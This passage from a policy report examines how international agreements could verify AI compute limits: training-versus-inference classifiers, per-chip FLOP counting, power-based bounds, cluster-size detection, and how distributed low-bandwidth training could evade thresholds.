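If Kimpson's seemingly far better rate of one false alarm in 8.8 chip-hours held across 100,000 chips, they would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. Even at ten minutes each, checking them would take 1,900 people working around the clock. The rate is also based on a single alarm, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 an hour, and higher still if the chips were serving users instead of sitting mostly idle.

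The problem is more immediate for a rule that stops chips automatically. Suppose 64 chips together serve one model, and a flag on any of them halts the group. The chance of a false stop in each 30-second window is about 86% if each chip has a 3.06% false-positive rate and errors are independent. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so a verifier could require a higher probability before flagging a chip. That would reduce false stops, but the classifier would miss more real training.

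### What more windows and more chips can repair

A verifier can wait for evidence from several windows before acting, because large training runs last for weeks, and 100 days contain 288,000 windows of 30 seconds. Suppose a rule flags a chip only when at least six of ten successive windows look like training. If errors were independent, the rule would wrongly flag about one chip in six million in each five-minute period, or four or five false flags a day across 100,000 chips. It would still catch practically every chip that trained throughout.

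Kimpson's requirement of three windows in five works the same way. About 0.6% of the decode windows on the test day crossed the threshold, but too few fell close together to raise an alarm.

But errors are probably not independent. One likely reason for a false flag is that a permitted job resembles training, and it will still resemble training five minutes later. In the extreme case, the 3.06% could come entirely from a few kinds of job that the classifier always misclassifies. The same 3,060 chips would then stay flagged however long the verifier waited.

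Kimpson found an example close to this extreme. Using Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, Kimpson rebuilt two versions of their classifier and applied them to the new recordings. The version also trained on examples of disguised training flagged every window of declared prefill as training, while the version without those examples flagged only 2.4%. This suggests that making a classifier harder to deceive can make it wrong about a whole category of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp's own version might not do the same, because Kimpson's sensor sampled more slowly and the rebuilt classifier was less accurate than the original even on the original data. Some companies dedicate groups of servers to prefill, and a classifier with this flaw could permanently flag every chip in such a group.

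Comparing many chips has the same weakness. Sixty-four chips that serve the same model with the same software are likely to produce the same error, so 64 matching flags may be little stronger evidence than one. Timing can also make errors coincide. In Kimpson's five recordings of decode, the monitor flagged 5 of 850 windows, and each was the first window of its recording. If an operator started the same job on 1,000 chips at once, such errors would all occur together.

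Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power readings for a whole data centre to develop a test that adds up evidence over a day. The test scores how surprising each five-minute window is, multiplies the scores together, and raises an alarm when the product passes a fixed limit. It gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a forbidden run. The method's guarantee assumes that windows are independent when there is no forbidden run, and they warn that a real facility's false alarms could be more correlated. They also note that permitted inference can have a regular rhythm like that of training, for instance when an operator runs a large batch of test questions through a model.

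Persistent errors may at least be easier to investigate than random ones. If 3,000 flagged chips turn out to be running the same prefill software, an inspector can examine that software once and add it to the examples of permitted work, but training that closely resembles prefill then becomes harder to find. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but does not necessarily mean a violation. Using all three methods this way seems sensible at their present error rates. A classifier could greatly reduce the number of chips that inspectors need to look at, but automatically halting every flagged chip would stop a lot of lawful work.

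### When the right label misses the rule

Even a monitor that never made a mistake might not detect all the training an agreement is meant to cover, because training now includes a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model first makes many attempts at a task, known as rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and the training software then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing rollouts is ordinary inference. A chip that only produces rollouts never computes a gradient, so a classifier would correctly label its activity "inference", although the training could not proceed without those rollouts.

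Most of the chips in a training run can be doing inference. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a model with about 500 billion parameters. The first stage, which used existing text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. The company later ran reinforcement learning for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips. For every chip that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 others produced attempts, so 80 to 84% of the chips were doing inference. These inference chips account for more than half of the chip time in the two stages together.

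Other figures from 2026 are mostly lower but still large:

- *Qwen-CUA* (2026), on a model that operates computers, describes 512 chips split evenly between training and producing attempts.
- Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured the time that a 32-billion-parameter model spent on each part of the process. Producing attempts took 49% of the average step, or 58% when the model wrote out long chains of reasoning.
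- *SortedRL* (2026) gives a share of up to 70% of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.
- *BatchGen* (2026) gives 60 to 80% of training time.

These are shares of chips, resources or time, not of operations (FLOP). Inference tends to use a chip's arithmetic units less fully than training does. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning reaches 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for ordinary training. Inference therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of a run's operations than of its chips.

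A rule on cluster size that counted only the chips labelled "training" would still badly underestimate the size of such a run. At full capacity, Reflection AI's set-up had 1,920 chips updating the weights and 8,576 producing attempts. Even a perfect classifier would label the first group as training and the second as inference, so the rule would count less than a fifth of the run's chips.

A chip can also switch between training and inference from one minute to the next. *Relax* (2026), a paper on software for reinforcement learning, describes one arrangement in which separate groups of chips do the training and the inference, as at Reflection AI, and another in which the same chips alternate between the two. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system of the second kind, in which every chip switches between an "infer" state and a "train" state.

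This undermines the obvious remedy for false alarms, which is to flag a chip only if several windows look like training, such as six of ten successive 30-second windows. *SortedRL* reports that a round of attempts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, so this rule could correctly find only inference for several five-minute periods in a row. Averaging over a whole day doesn't help if producing attempts takes 70% of the time, because most windows would still be inference. The verifier could instead flag any chip that trains at all during the day, but then isolated errors would cause false alarms again, and most of the benefit of combining windows would disappear.

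One useful clue in a chip's record is how often the model's weights are replaced. Chips that produce attempts need the latest version of the model, and at Reflection AI they repeatedly fetched new weights from the memory of the chips doing the training. A commercial service has less reason to replace its weights so often. A monitor that could read the chip's memory or incoming traffic might therefore detect that this kind of inference is part of a training run. None of the three experiments tested this, and a probe on a power cable could not observe the new weights directly.

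Other inference that supports training lacks this clue because the model's weights stay fixed, as they do when a model serves customers. In some of Reflection AI's tasks, a separate model judged the attempts. At a later stage, two finished models acted as teachers, and a new model learned to match the probabilities they gave to each token.

Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, is even harder to recognise. Reflection AI used text generated by its two teacher models to prepare the new one. An operator can store such text and train on it months later, on different chips. Negotiators could cover this case by counting inference as training whenever its output is used to train a model, but a chip's record would not show whether its work met that definition. The record is the same whether the operator deletes the chip's answers to customers or later trains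 a model on them.

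## Can the amount of computation on one chip be measured?

A classifier identifies the kind of work a chip is doing, but a compute limit depends on how much work it does. Of two chips correctly labelled "training", one could perform several times as many operations as the other. A count of every operation would also include the inference that supports reinforcement learning, which a "training" label leaves out.

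A verifier could estimate how much computation a chip has done in four ways: multiply the chip's rated speed by the time it was switched on, read its hardware counters, add up the instructions sent to it, or infer the amount from its power use.

### Rated speed and time

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimates a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, their rated peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieve. For a single chip, leaving out utilisation gives a ceiling:

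operations ≤ rated peak speed × time switched on

To calculate the most computation a chip could have done, the verifier needs to know only the chip model and the hours it ran. The chip's design determines its peak speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the H100, which has 132 processing blocks that can each do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Its peak is therefore 989 trillion operations a second.

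If the ceiling is below a limit, the chip cannot have exceeded that limit. If the ceiling is above the limit, the chip may still have stayed within it, because an idle chip has the same ceiling as a busy one. The Joint Research Centre puts typical utilisation during training at 20 to 60%, so even then the ceiling would be 1.7 to 5 times the computation actually done.

### Why one FLOP is not a fixed unit

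The ceiling also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it arranges them. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry, so a chip can do more of it per second. NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, peaks at 19.5 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 156 trillion in a shortened 32-bit format called TF32, 312 trillion at 16 bits and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. Its ceiling for one day therefore ranges from 1.7 × 10^18 to 5.4 × 10^19 operations.

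The fastest of these formats isn't floating-point, so a limit on "FLOP", read literally, would not cover it. Heim and Koessler avoid this problem in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by counting operations of every type. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares machines only by their 16-bit speed and acknowledges that this misses the gains from shorter formats.

An agreement could instead give each format a weight. One proposal defines a "standard FLOP" and suggests counting a multiplication as 0.7 standard FLOPs at 4 bits, 1.0 at 8 bits, 1.2 at 16 bits, 1.3 at 32 bits and 1.33 at 64 bits. These numbers are only a starting point for negotiation. Ideally, they would come from experiments that train the same model in different formats and compare how well each version predicts text. The small differences between the weights fit the Joint Research Centre's view that, for the same number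 of operations, a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained at 16 bits.

Other weights would give very different results. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026), a study of small medical models, counts "bit operations" by weighting each multiply-and-add by the product of its two inputs' bit widths, so a 4-bit operation counts as 16 and a 16-bit operation as 256. At peak speed, NVIDIA's Rubin chip does almost nine times as many operations per hour at 4 bits as at 16. An hour of 4-bit training would therefore count about five times as much as an hour of 16-bit training in standard FLOP, but only about half as much in bit operations. Standard FLOP seems more suitable for a rule meant to limit what models can do, because bit operations are a stand-in for hardware cost.

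Weights based on each format's speed would need constant revision. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), NVIDIA's B200 is equally fast with 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers, while its B300 is about 30 times faster with 8-bit floating-point numbers than with 8-bit integers.

US export rules used to rate computers by a formula that included operations on short numbers. In 2006 the government replaced it with a measure based on floating-point arithmetic with at least 64 bits. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had not kept up with changes in computer design. AI hardware then moved towards shorter numbers. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) puts the move to 16 bits in 2016, to 8 bits in 2022 and to 4 bits in 2025. A limit that used the 2006 measure would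 now miss nearly all AI training.

### Operations needed and operations executed

Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count the operations the training method needs or those the chip executes. The chip multiplies matrices in tiles of fixed size and fills any incomplete tiles with zeros. For large matrices of convenient sizes, Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding added 2 to 3% to the operation count on average and about 9% at most.

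To save memory, training software often discards the activations from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. This recomputation raises the computation from 6 FLOP per weight per token to about 8. In a run on 256 chips, the software reported 26% of peak speed, while the hardware counters indicated 34%. When the engineers included recomputation, the software's figure rose to 33%.

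The gap can be far larger outside AI. Some scientific programs need 64-bit arithmetic, which newer chips can imitate by combining many operations on shorter numbers. The speeds in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* imply about 37 8-bit floating-point operations for each 64-bit one, so a weather simulation run this way could appear to do about 37 times as much computation as it needs.

The EU's guidelines let developers who report their own compute estimate it from either hardware use or the model's architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Joint Research Centre compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that the two estimates in each pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference may be tolerable for a reporting requirement, but rival states could easily disagree about whether a run close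 to a ban threshold had crossed it.

### Counting with hardware counters

Some profiling tools count arithmetic instructions, which an analyst then converts into operations. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI computers, counts an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step as two operations. For one generation of chips, it multiplies its count for the tensor cores by 2,048. Like other detailed profiling, counting instructions is too slow to run continuously on a large training job.

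Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA developed a lower-overhead method that uses only readings of the clock speed and how often the tensor cores are busy.

share of peak speed = share of cycles with tensor cores busy × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If an H100's tensor cores are busy for 60% of cycles and the clock runs at five-sixths of its maximum, the chip is working at 50% of peak. Multiplying that percentage by the chip's rated peak and the running time gives the number of operations. The method ignores arithmetic outside the tensor cores, but matrix multiplication makes up about 99.8% of the operations in a typical language-model layer.

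In controlled tests, after a correction for padding, the counters' estimate was within two percentage points of the true share of peak for at least 95% of multiplications in every format. On 608 real training jobs, the counters and the training software differed by 6.2 points on average. Some of this difference came from errors in the software. For one job on 288 chips, it reported 54% of peak because its formula overstated the size of parts of the model. The counters gave 26%, and the corrected formula gave 18%.

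These two readings don't show which number format the chip used. An H100 running at 50% of peak for a day does 4.3 × 10^19 operations if they are all 16-bit, and twice as many if they are all 8-bit. Real runs mix formats. When Pedersen and colleagues monitored a run on 6,144 chips that used 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, they had to weight each format's peak speed by its share of the work, which the two counters could not measure.

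A verifier can also trust the counters only as much as it trusts the path through which it reads them. Ansari considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest way to meter compute, but also the least secure against a determined cheat, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

### Adding up the instructions

The kernels sent to a chip specify the size and format of each matrix multiplication, so a monitor can calculate the operations and add them up. The names of NVIDIA's main multiplication kernels also include the tile sizes. Pedersen and colleagues used these to predict the number of executed operations, including padding, to within 1,000 in every case they tested. For comparison, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations. For some other kernels, not all tile sizes are available in advance, so the monitor would have to inspect the kernels as they run.

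An operator could declare the whole program beforehand. Petrie and Aarne point out that this works when the steps are fixed, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, where each token's path depends on the data. There is also a general mathematical limit on what anyone can determine about a program without running it. The monitor avoids both problems if it logs each operation as the chip performs it.

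The log is accurate only if the chip does what the kernels specify. The Guarantee Processor's random rechecks could test this. If it rechecked one result in 192, it would probably miss a single false result, but it would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 false results. The rechecks would cover only operations in the log, so they would not reveal any that were left out.

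### Why power gives only a loose bound

Every operation uses some energy, so a power reading puts some limit on the amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight that limit is. They start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power that doesn't depend on the rate of computation, such as leakage in the circuits and cooling. Over a period of time, the relation becomes:

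total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead energy

The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data, where the chip stores the data and the supply voltage, so the verifier cannot count operations by subtracting the overhead and dividing by a constant. On an A100, changing the format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The 100 joules left after subtracting the overhead could mean 100 operations at 1 joule each or 50 at 2 joules each. Many workloads fit the same power trace, and the verifier could not distinguish them even with a perfect meter.

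They measure this ambiguity with beta (β), the largest amount of undeclared computation that the power trace cannot rule out, divided by the amount the chip could do in the same period at peak speed in the declared format. This assumes that the work the operator declared really ran and that the meter is accurate. A β of 0 means the verifier can rule out any undeclared work, while a β of 1 means the undeclared work could equal everything the chip could do in that period at peak speed in the declared format.

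Two limits determine β. The first comes from energy. The verifier can object only if the chip used more energy than the declared work could possibly explain. Suppose each declared operation costs between r_low and r_high, each undeclared operation costs at least r_min, and the overhead energy is uncertain by an amount ΔE. If the declared work was as cheap as possible, the unexplained energy could be as much as the number of declared operations times (r_high − r_low), plus ΔE. Dividing by r_min gives the largest number of undeclared operations that this energy could pay for. If C is the chip's capacity over the period and h is the share of it that the declared work takes up, then as a share of capacity:

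energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_min + ΔE ÷ (r_min × C)

The second limit is time. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If undeclared work could use a format γ times as fast as the declared one:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two.

For example, suppose a chip can do 100 operations in some period and the operator declares 40. Each declared operation uses 2 to 3 joules, each undeclared one uses at least 1 joule, and the overhead is 20 to 30 joules. The declared work and overhead could together use as little as 40 × 2 + 20 = 100 joules or as much as 40 × 3 + 30 = 150. If they use only 100, the chip could do up to 50 undeclared operations without the total exceeding 150. If all work runs at the same speed, the chip has time for 60 undeclared operations, so energy is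 the tighter limit and β is 0.5. The table shows how β changes with the amount of declared work.

| Declared operations, out of 100 | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Undeclared computation is limited by the uncertainty about the declared computation's energy use and by the time left on the chip. The uncertainty is small when the operator declares little computation, and the remaining time is short when it declares a lot, so the worst case is in between, where the two limits are equal.

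### Measurements on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100 chips. Declared 16-bit work used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and undeclared work used at least 0.51. Overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. The chip's rated speed is twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit ones, so γ is 2. The energy limit is then about 2.14 × h + 0.26, and the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − h). The two limits are equal when declared work takes up 42% of capacity (h = 0.42), which gives β = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip can do more operations in a faster format than in the declared one.

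This worst case occurs at 42% utilisation, which is well within the normal range for training. But the calculation sets every uncertain quantity to its least favourable value, and a real chip may not be able to reach all of those values together. A separate comparison therefore used pairs of jobs with the same declared work and closely matched energy use, in which only one job did additional work. The largest amount of additional work that passed the power check was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip is somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

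More information lowers the upper bound. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| Power use, and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, found by repeating it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
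| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The verifier can remove most of the uncertainty about the energy used by the declared work by repeating that work. But the verifier must know the clock speed of the original run, because voltage and therefore energy vary with it. Without the clock speed, β stays close to 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for checking it. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a difference of 0.2, the figure would be about 0.54.

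The next reduction in β, to 0.071, depends on an assumption about the undeclared work that cannot be confirmed from the power trace. The assumption raises the minimum energy from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules, the lower of the figures for two versions of a language-model layer running on real text. Other useful computation might use less energy. Most of the ambiguity that remains when β is 0.059 comes from overhead, and a trusted direct measurement of that overhead would lower β to about 0.03.

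If the bound of 0.059 applied to each of 100,000 A100s in a large facility, the undeclared work could equal that of 5,900 chips running at full speed, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Kimpson and colleagues have not shown that the bound extends to a whole facility, where chips share power supplies and cooling and the operator can divide the work among them in many ways. They also measured energy with the chip's own counter. An outside meter would include losses in the power supply, which would make the overhead less certain.

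### What a trustworthy local count needs

A good local count would combine an instruction log with the tensor-core counter. The log gives the format and size of each operation but could be incomplete. The counter doesn't record the format, but it covers all tensor-core work, including any the log omits. A verifier could calculate how many busy cycles the logged kernels should have taken and compare that with the counter. If the logged kernels accounted for 40% of cycles and the counter showed 60%, the log would be missing some tensor-core work.

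For this to work, both records would have to come through a protected path, cover the whole period without gaps and use a reliable clock. Recomputing a random sample of the logged results could test whether they are genuine. The chip's rated ceiling and an outside power meter would provide independent checks for large errors, though power readings could not replace the count. The agreement would have to set the weight of each format and specify whether padding and recomputation count.

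The count does not have to be exact. The Joint Research Centre treats every such figure as an approximation and suggests an allowed margin of error. An error of a few percent matters little when proposed limits differ by factors of ten, but mistaking 4-bit work on a Rubin chip for 16-bit work would make the count almost nine times too low.

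## Can one chip tell how many others are in the run?

An accurate count from one chip covers only that chip's share of the work. The chips in a large run do roughly equal shares, so a monitor that also had the number of chips could multiply the two to estimate the total. It could also use the number of chips to check compliance with rules on cluster size. The obvious place to look for that number is the chip's links, because everything the chip receives from the rest of the run arrives through them.

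### What the traffic reveals

A monitor on one chip can record which devices the chip exchanges data with, how large the messages are and when they arrive. How much this reveals about the size of the run depends on how the chips average their gradients. In the crudest method, every chip sends its whole gradient to every other chip. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives each chip's traffic as N − 1 times the gradient size for N chips, so a monitor could calculate N from the traffic and the gradient size. Large runs use other methods because this one wastes too much bandwidth.

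A standard choice is ring all-reduce, which Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr (2026), in *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce*, describe step by step. The chips form a logical ring, and each one sends data only to the next chip and receives data only from the one before. Each chip divides its gradient into N equal chunks. In every round of the first phase, each chip sends one chunk to its successor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each chip holds one chunk that includes the contributions of all N chips. The finished chunks then travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them. Each chip has now sent 2 × (N − 1) chunks:

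data sent by each chip = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × gradient size

In a ring all-reduce, each chip sends 1.75 times the gradient size with 8 chips and 1.998 times with 1,024, and the multiple never reaches 2. *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020) cites a 2009 proof that no other all-reduce method uses bandwidth better. According to *Horovod* (2018), the Chinese company Baidu popularised the ring for deep learning in 2017. Engineers like it because adding chips hardly increases each chip's traffic. For the same reason, a chip can infer little from its traffic about how many others are in the run.

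In the earlier example of a 200-billion-parameter model spread over groups of 64 chips, each chip averages its gradients with the matching chip in every other group. N is therefore the number of groups, which is 8 in the small run and 190 in the very large one. At 2 bytes per parameter, each chip's gradient takes up 6.25 gigabytes.

| Chips in the ring | Data sent per step | Chunk size | Rounds |
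|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.9 GB | 781 MB | 14 |
| 190 | 12.4 GB | 33 MB | 378 |
| 1,024 | 12.5 GB | 6 MB | 2,046 |

The total amount of data could distinguish the small run from the large one, but it gives a poor estimate of the number of chips in larger runs. If the monitor overestimated the gradient size by 1%, it would calculate 66 chips instead of 190. If it underestimated by 1%, it would get a ratio of data to gradient size above 2, which no ring can produce.

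Chunk size and the number of rounds are much better evidence. N is the gradient size divided by the chunk size. It is also one more than half the number of rounds, so a monitor that could count the rounds exactly wouldn't need to know the gradient size.

### Why the operator can hide the number

In practice the rounds are hard to pick out from a record of network traffic. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines the communication library that NVIDIA's chips normally use. The library divides each all-reduce among several parallel channels, and the network cards send data from 512-kilobyte buffers. A 33-megabyte chunk and a 781-megabyte chunk would both leave the machine as a stream of similar small pieces.

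A monitor could more easily read the group sizes that the library gives each chip. In the large run, a chip might belong to one group of 8 that shares its layers, one of 8 pipeline stages and one of 190 that averages gradients. If the monitor read all three sizes, it could multiply them to get 12,160. But the operator's software supplies these numbers, and the operator can arrange the groups differently.

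One such arrangement is the hierarchical all-reduce, an ordinary way to save time. *Communication optimization strategies* describes how it works. Small groups of chips first average among themselves, then one chip from each group joins a second ring to combine the groups' results and sends the final result back to its group. With 1,024 chips in groups of eight, this takes 282 steps instead of 2,046. Seven of every eight chips exchange data only within their own group, so the pattern of their traffic doesn't depend on the number of groups.

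In other methods, too, traffic does not reliably indicate the number of chips. In the tree method, according to *Snoopie* (2026), the amount a chip exchanges depends on its position. It is twice the gradient size, or half that if the chip is at the end of a chain. An all-pairs method in *GC3* (2022) always takes two rounds, but it does reveal N because each chip exchanges data with every other chip. This method is useful only for small messages.

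A chip can't work out how many others are in the run from timing either. Fazel and colleagues give the usual formula for the time a ring takes, in which each round adds a fixed delay. Hu and colleagues put this delay at about 6 microseconds for large messages. In a ring of 190 chips, the delays add up to 2.3 milliseconds, while sending 12.4 gigabytes at a typical 400 gigabits a second takes about 250 milliseconds. A slightly slower cable would have the same effect as a larger ring. The time chips spend waiting is no better guide. In a model where every delay is random, Fazel and colleagues found that the idle share settles at about 50% as the ring grows.

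All these difficulties arise because a sum of gradients takes up the same number of bytes whether two chips or two thousand contributed to it. If an operator controls the device that delivers the sum, the chip's traffic may carry no information about how many chips contributed. A trustworthy figure for cluster size therefore requires an additional hardware feature.

### Declaring the cluster before it starts

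Petrie and Aarne propose letting chips exchange data only after their Guarantee Processors have set up encrypted links according to a declared plan. The setup uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only that device can decrypt it.

1. The operator declares a graph of all the pairs of devices that may communicate, with a unique ID for each device.
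2. Each Guarantee Processor reads the graph and lists the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, in one of the two ways described below.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its outgoing link.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
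7. They load the key into the hardware on their incoming links, so that they can read the sender's data.

The two versions differ at step 3. With external approval, each Guarantee Processor requests permission from a governance system to send to the devices on its list. The system returns a certificate and the public keys, and it can set limits on bandwidth or time. Because it receives requests from every chip in the cluster, it can combine the lists and count the chips. It could therefore refuse a cluster that was too large, even if each chip was in a ring, asked about only one successor, and had no count of the total.

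In the decentralised version, each Guarantee Processor looks up the public keys in a table it already holds. Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer to supply the table, or several governments to publish their own so that others can check that the tables match. Nobody outside the cluster has to learn its size, but each processor can still count the devices in the declared graph and refuse to start if there are too many.

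This is the closest a single chip comes to determining cluster size, but the processor counts only the devices declared in the graph it receives, and the seven steps do not ensure that every processor receives the same graph. An operator building a ring of 1,024 chips could give each chip a graph of eight devices that included its two neighbours. The processors could prevent this by sending a hash of the graph with the session key and rejecting any partner whose hash differed. Because the ring connects every chip to all the others through its neighbours, they would all have to hold the same graph.

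With that addition, the graph would set a reliable upper limit on the number of chips working together at one time, if an interlock covers every route out of each chip. It would miss any chips that worked on the model before or after a handover of the weights, so the total for the whole run also depends on records that stay with the weights, such as the FLOP log.

There are practical problems too. Some network switches add up gradients in transit, and those switches would need their own Guarantee Processors. The system must also handle broken chips, since every replacement changes the graph. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for designs that fix the membership in advance.

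### Limiting who can connect, and how fast

The best-known design of that kind is the "fixed set", which O'Gara and colleagues credit to a 2024 RAND report on hardware-enabled governance by Kulp and others. Each chip is assigned to a group called a pod and is authorised to use fast links only with the others in its pod. Links to anything outside are very slow. The chips test for unauthorised changes and stop working if they find any. The hardware therefore limits the number of chips on fast links to the size of the pod, without any chip measuring how many others are present.

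O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a more flexible cap, which a regulator can raise or lower. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its partners and accepts only as many as the cap allows. This restricts cluster size only if something else, such as the declared graph, covers the whole network. On its own, a cap of two would still allow a ring of any length, because each chip in a ring has only two neighbours.

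Both designs are also vulnerable to a few compromised devices, which could pass averaged gradients from one pod to the next while every other chip followed the rules. An operator might also send data through the host computer instead of the chips' own links.

A bandwidth cap requires no special features in the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes networking equipment that lets the chips in a pod communicate quickly but limits the bandwidth into and out of the pod. Inspectors and cameras would check the equipment, and a metal enclosure around each pod could block hidden radio links. The verifier wouldn't need access to the code, weights or data.

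The proposed cap on communication between pods relies on gradients being much larger than tokens. For example, in ordinary training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each pod of 128 H100s would have to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or roughly 131 gigabytes a second. The same pod doing inference needs at most about 85 kilobytes of tokens a second, about 1.5 million times less. A cap between these two rates would allow inference but make joint training across pods impractical.

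Scher and Thiergart then allow for better training methods, which might exchange 100 times less data 100 times less often. That would reduce the requirement to about 13 megabytes a second. To make even this kind of training 100 times slower, they suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction. Loading the Llama model at that speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a fast mode that could be used perhaps once every 48 hours.

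Like the fixed set, the cap limits how many chips can usefully train together without requiring any chip to determine the number. But it does not restrict work that sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that thousands of capped pods could still generate synthetic data for a model trained elsewhere.

### Training over slow links

How well these limits work depends on how much data separate groups of chips need to exchange. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each group holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a number of steps. The groups then average their changes to the weights and start again from the result. In their experiments, a model with 150 million parameters did about as well as with standard training, although its copies communicated only once every 500 steps.

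The method has since worked on much larger models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identified Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this type as of May 2026. It trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the amount at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Its developers compressed the updates by a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing.

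Rahman argues that an operator could use such methods to evade every existing or proposed compute threshold. In this scenario, the operator has about two years and divides the run among sites small enough to avoid registration, each with at most the equivalent of 16 H100s and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second. Rahman uses a simulator based on published experiments to estimate the cheapest hardware that would reach each level of compute.

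| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Chips at each site | Hardware cost | Compute a single data centre would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 16 H100 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 16 GH200 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 50 A100 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 16 H100 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The compute in the first column already allows for the inefficiency of working apart, so the chips in the last row would actually perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The final column is lower still for the larger runs because each site has little memory. This forces the model to be small, and training a small model on more and more text brings diminishing returns. For a treaty meant to limit what models can do, the final column is perhaps more relevant. It suggests that a very determined operator could nominally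 exceed 10^26 FLOP but would get a model worth about a fifth of that compute.

The larger figures are also uncertain. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, so the simulator extrapolates by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. It also assumes that the operator has enough text. The result that should worry negotiators most is in the first row, which needs much less extrapolation. There, two sites of 16 chips would exceed the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, at a cost of $1.6 million.

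The record of a chip at one of these sites would show training on 16 chips, with an update arriving from outside every few steps. The update is no larger when it combines thousands of sites than when it combines two, so no one could tell the number of sites from its size or source.

A fixed set of chips offers little protection here, because Rahman's operator would use just such a pod of 16 chips with a slow outside connection. Encrypted cluster formation should do better, since a site needs keys to exchange data even over a slow connection, but only if every chip has the hardware and data can't bypass it.

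A strict bandwidth cap can also still work. At 1 megabit a second, sending the 405-billion-parameter model's gradients would take 12 hours even if the operator compressed them by a factor of 150. At Llama's pace, about 7,000 training steps would pass between exchanges, 14 times as many as in the original DiLoCo experiments. In Rahman's own results, the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP rises from $31 million at 100 megabits a second to $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10.

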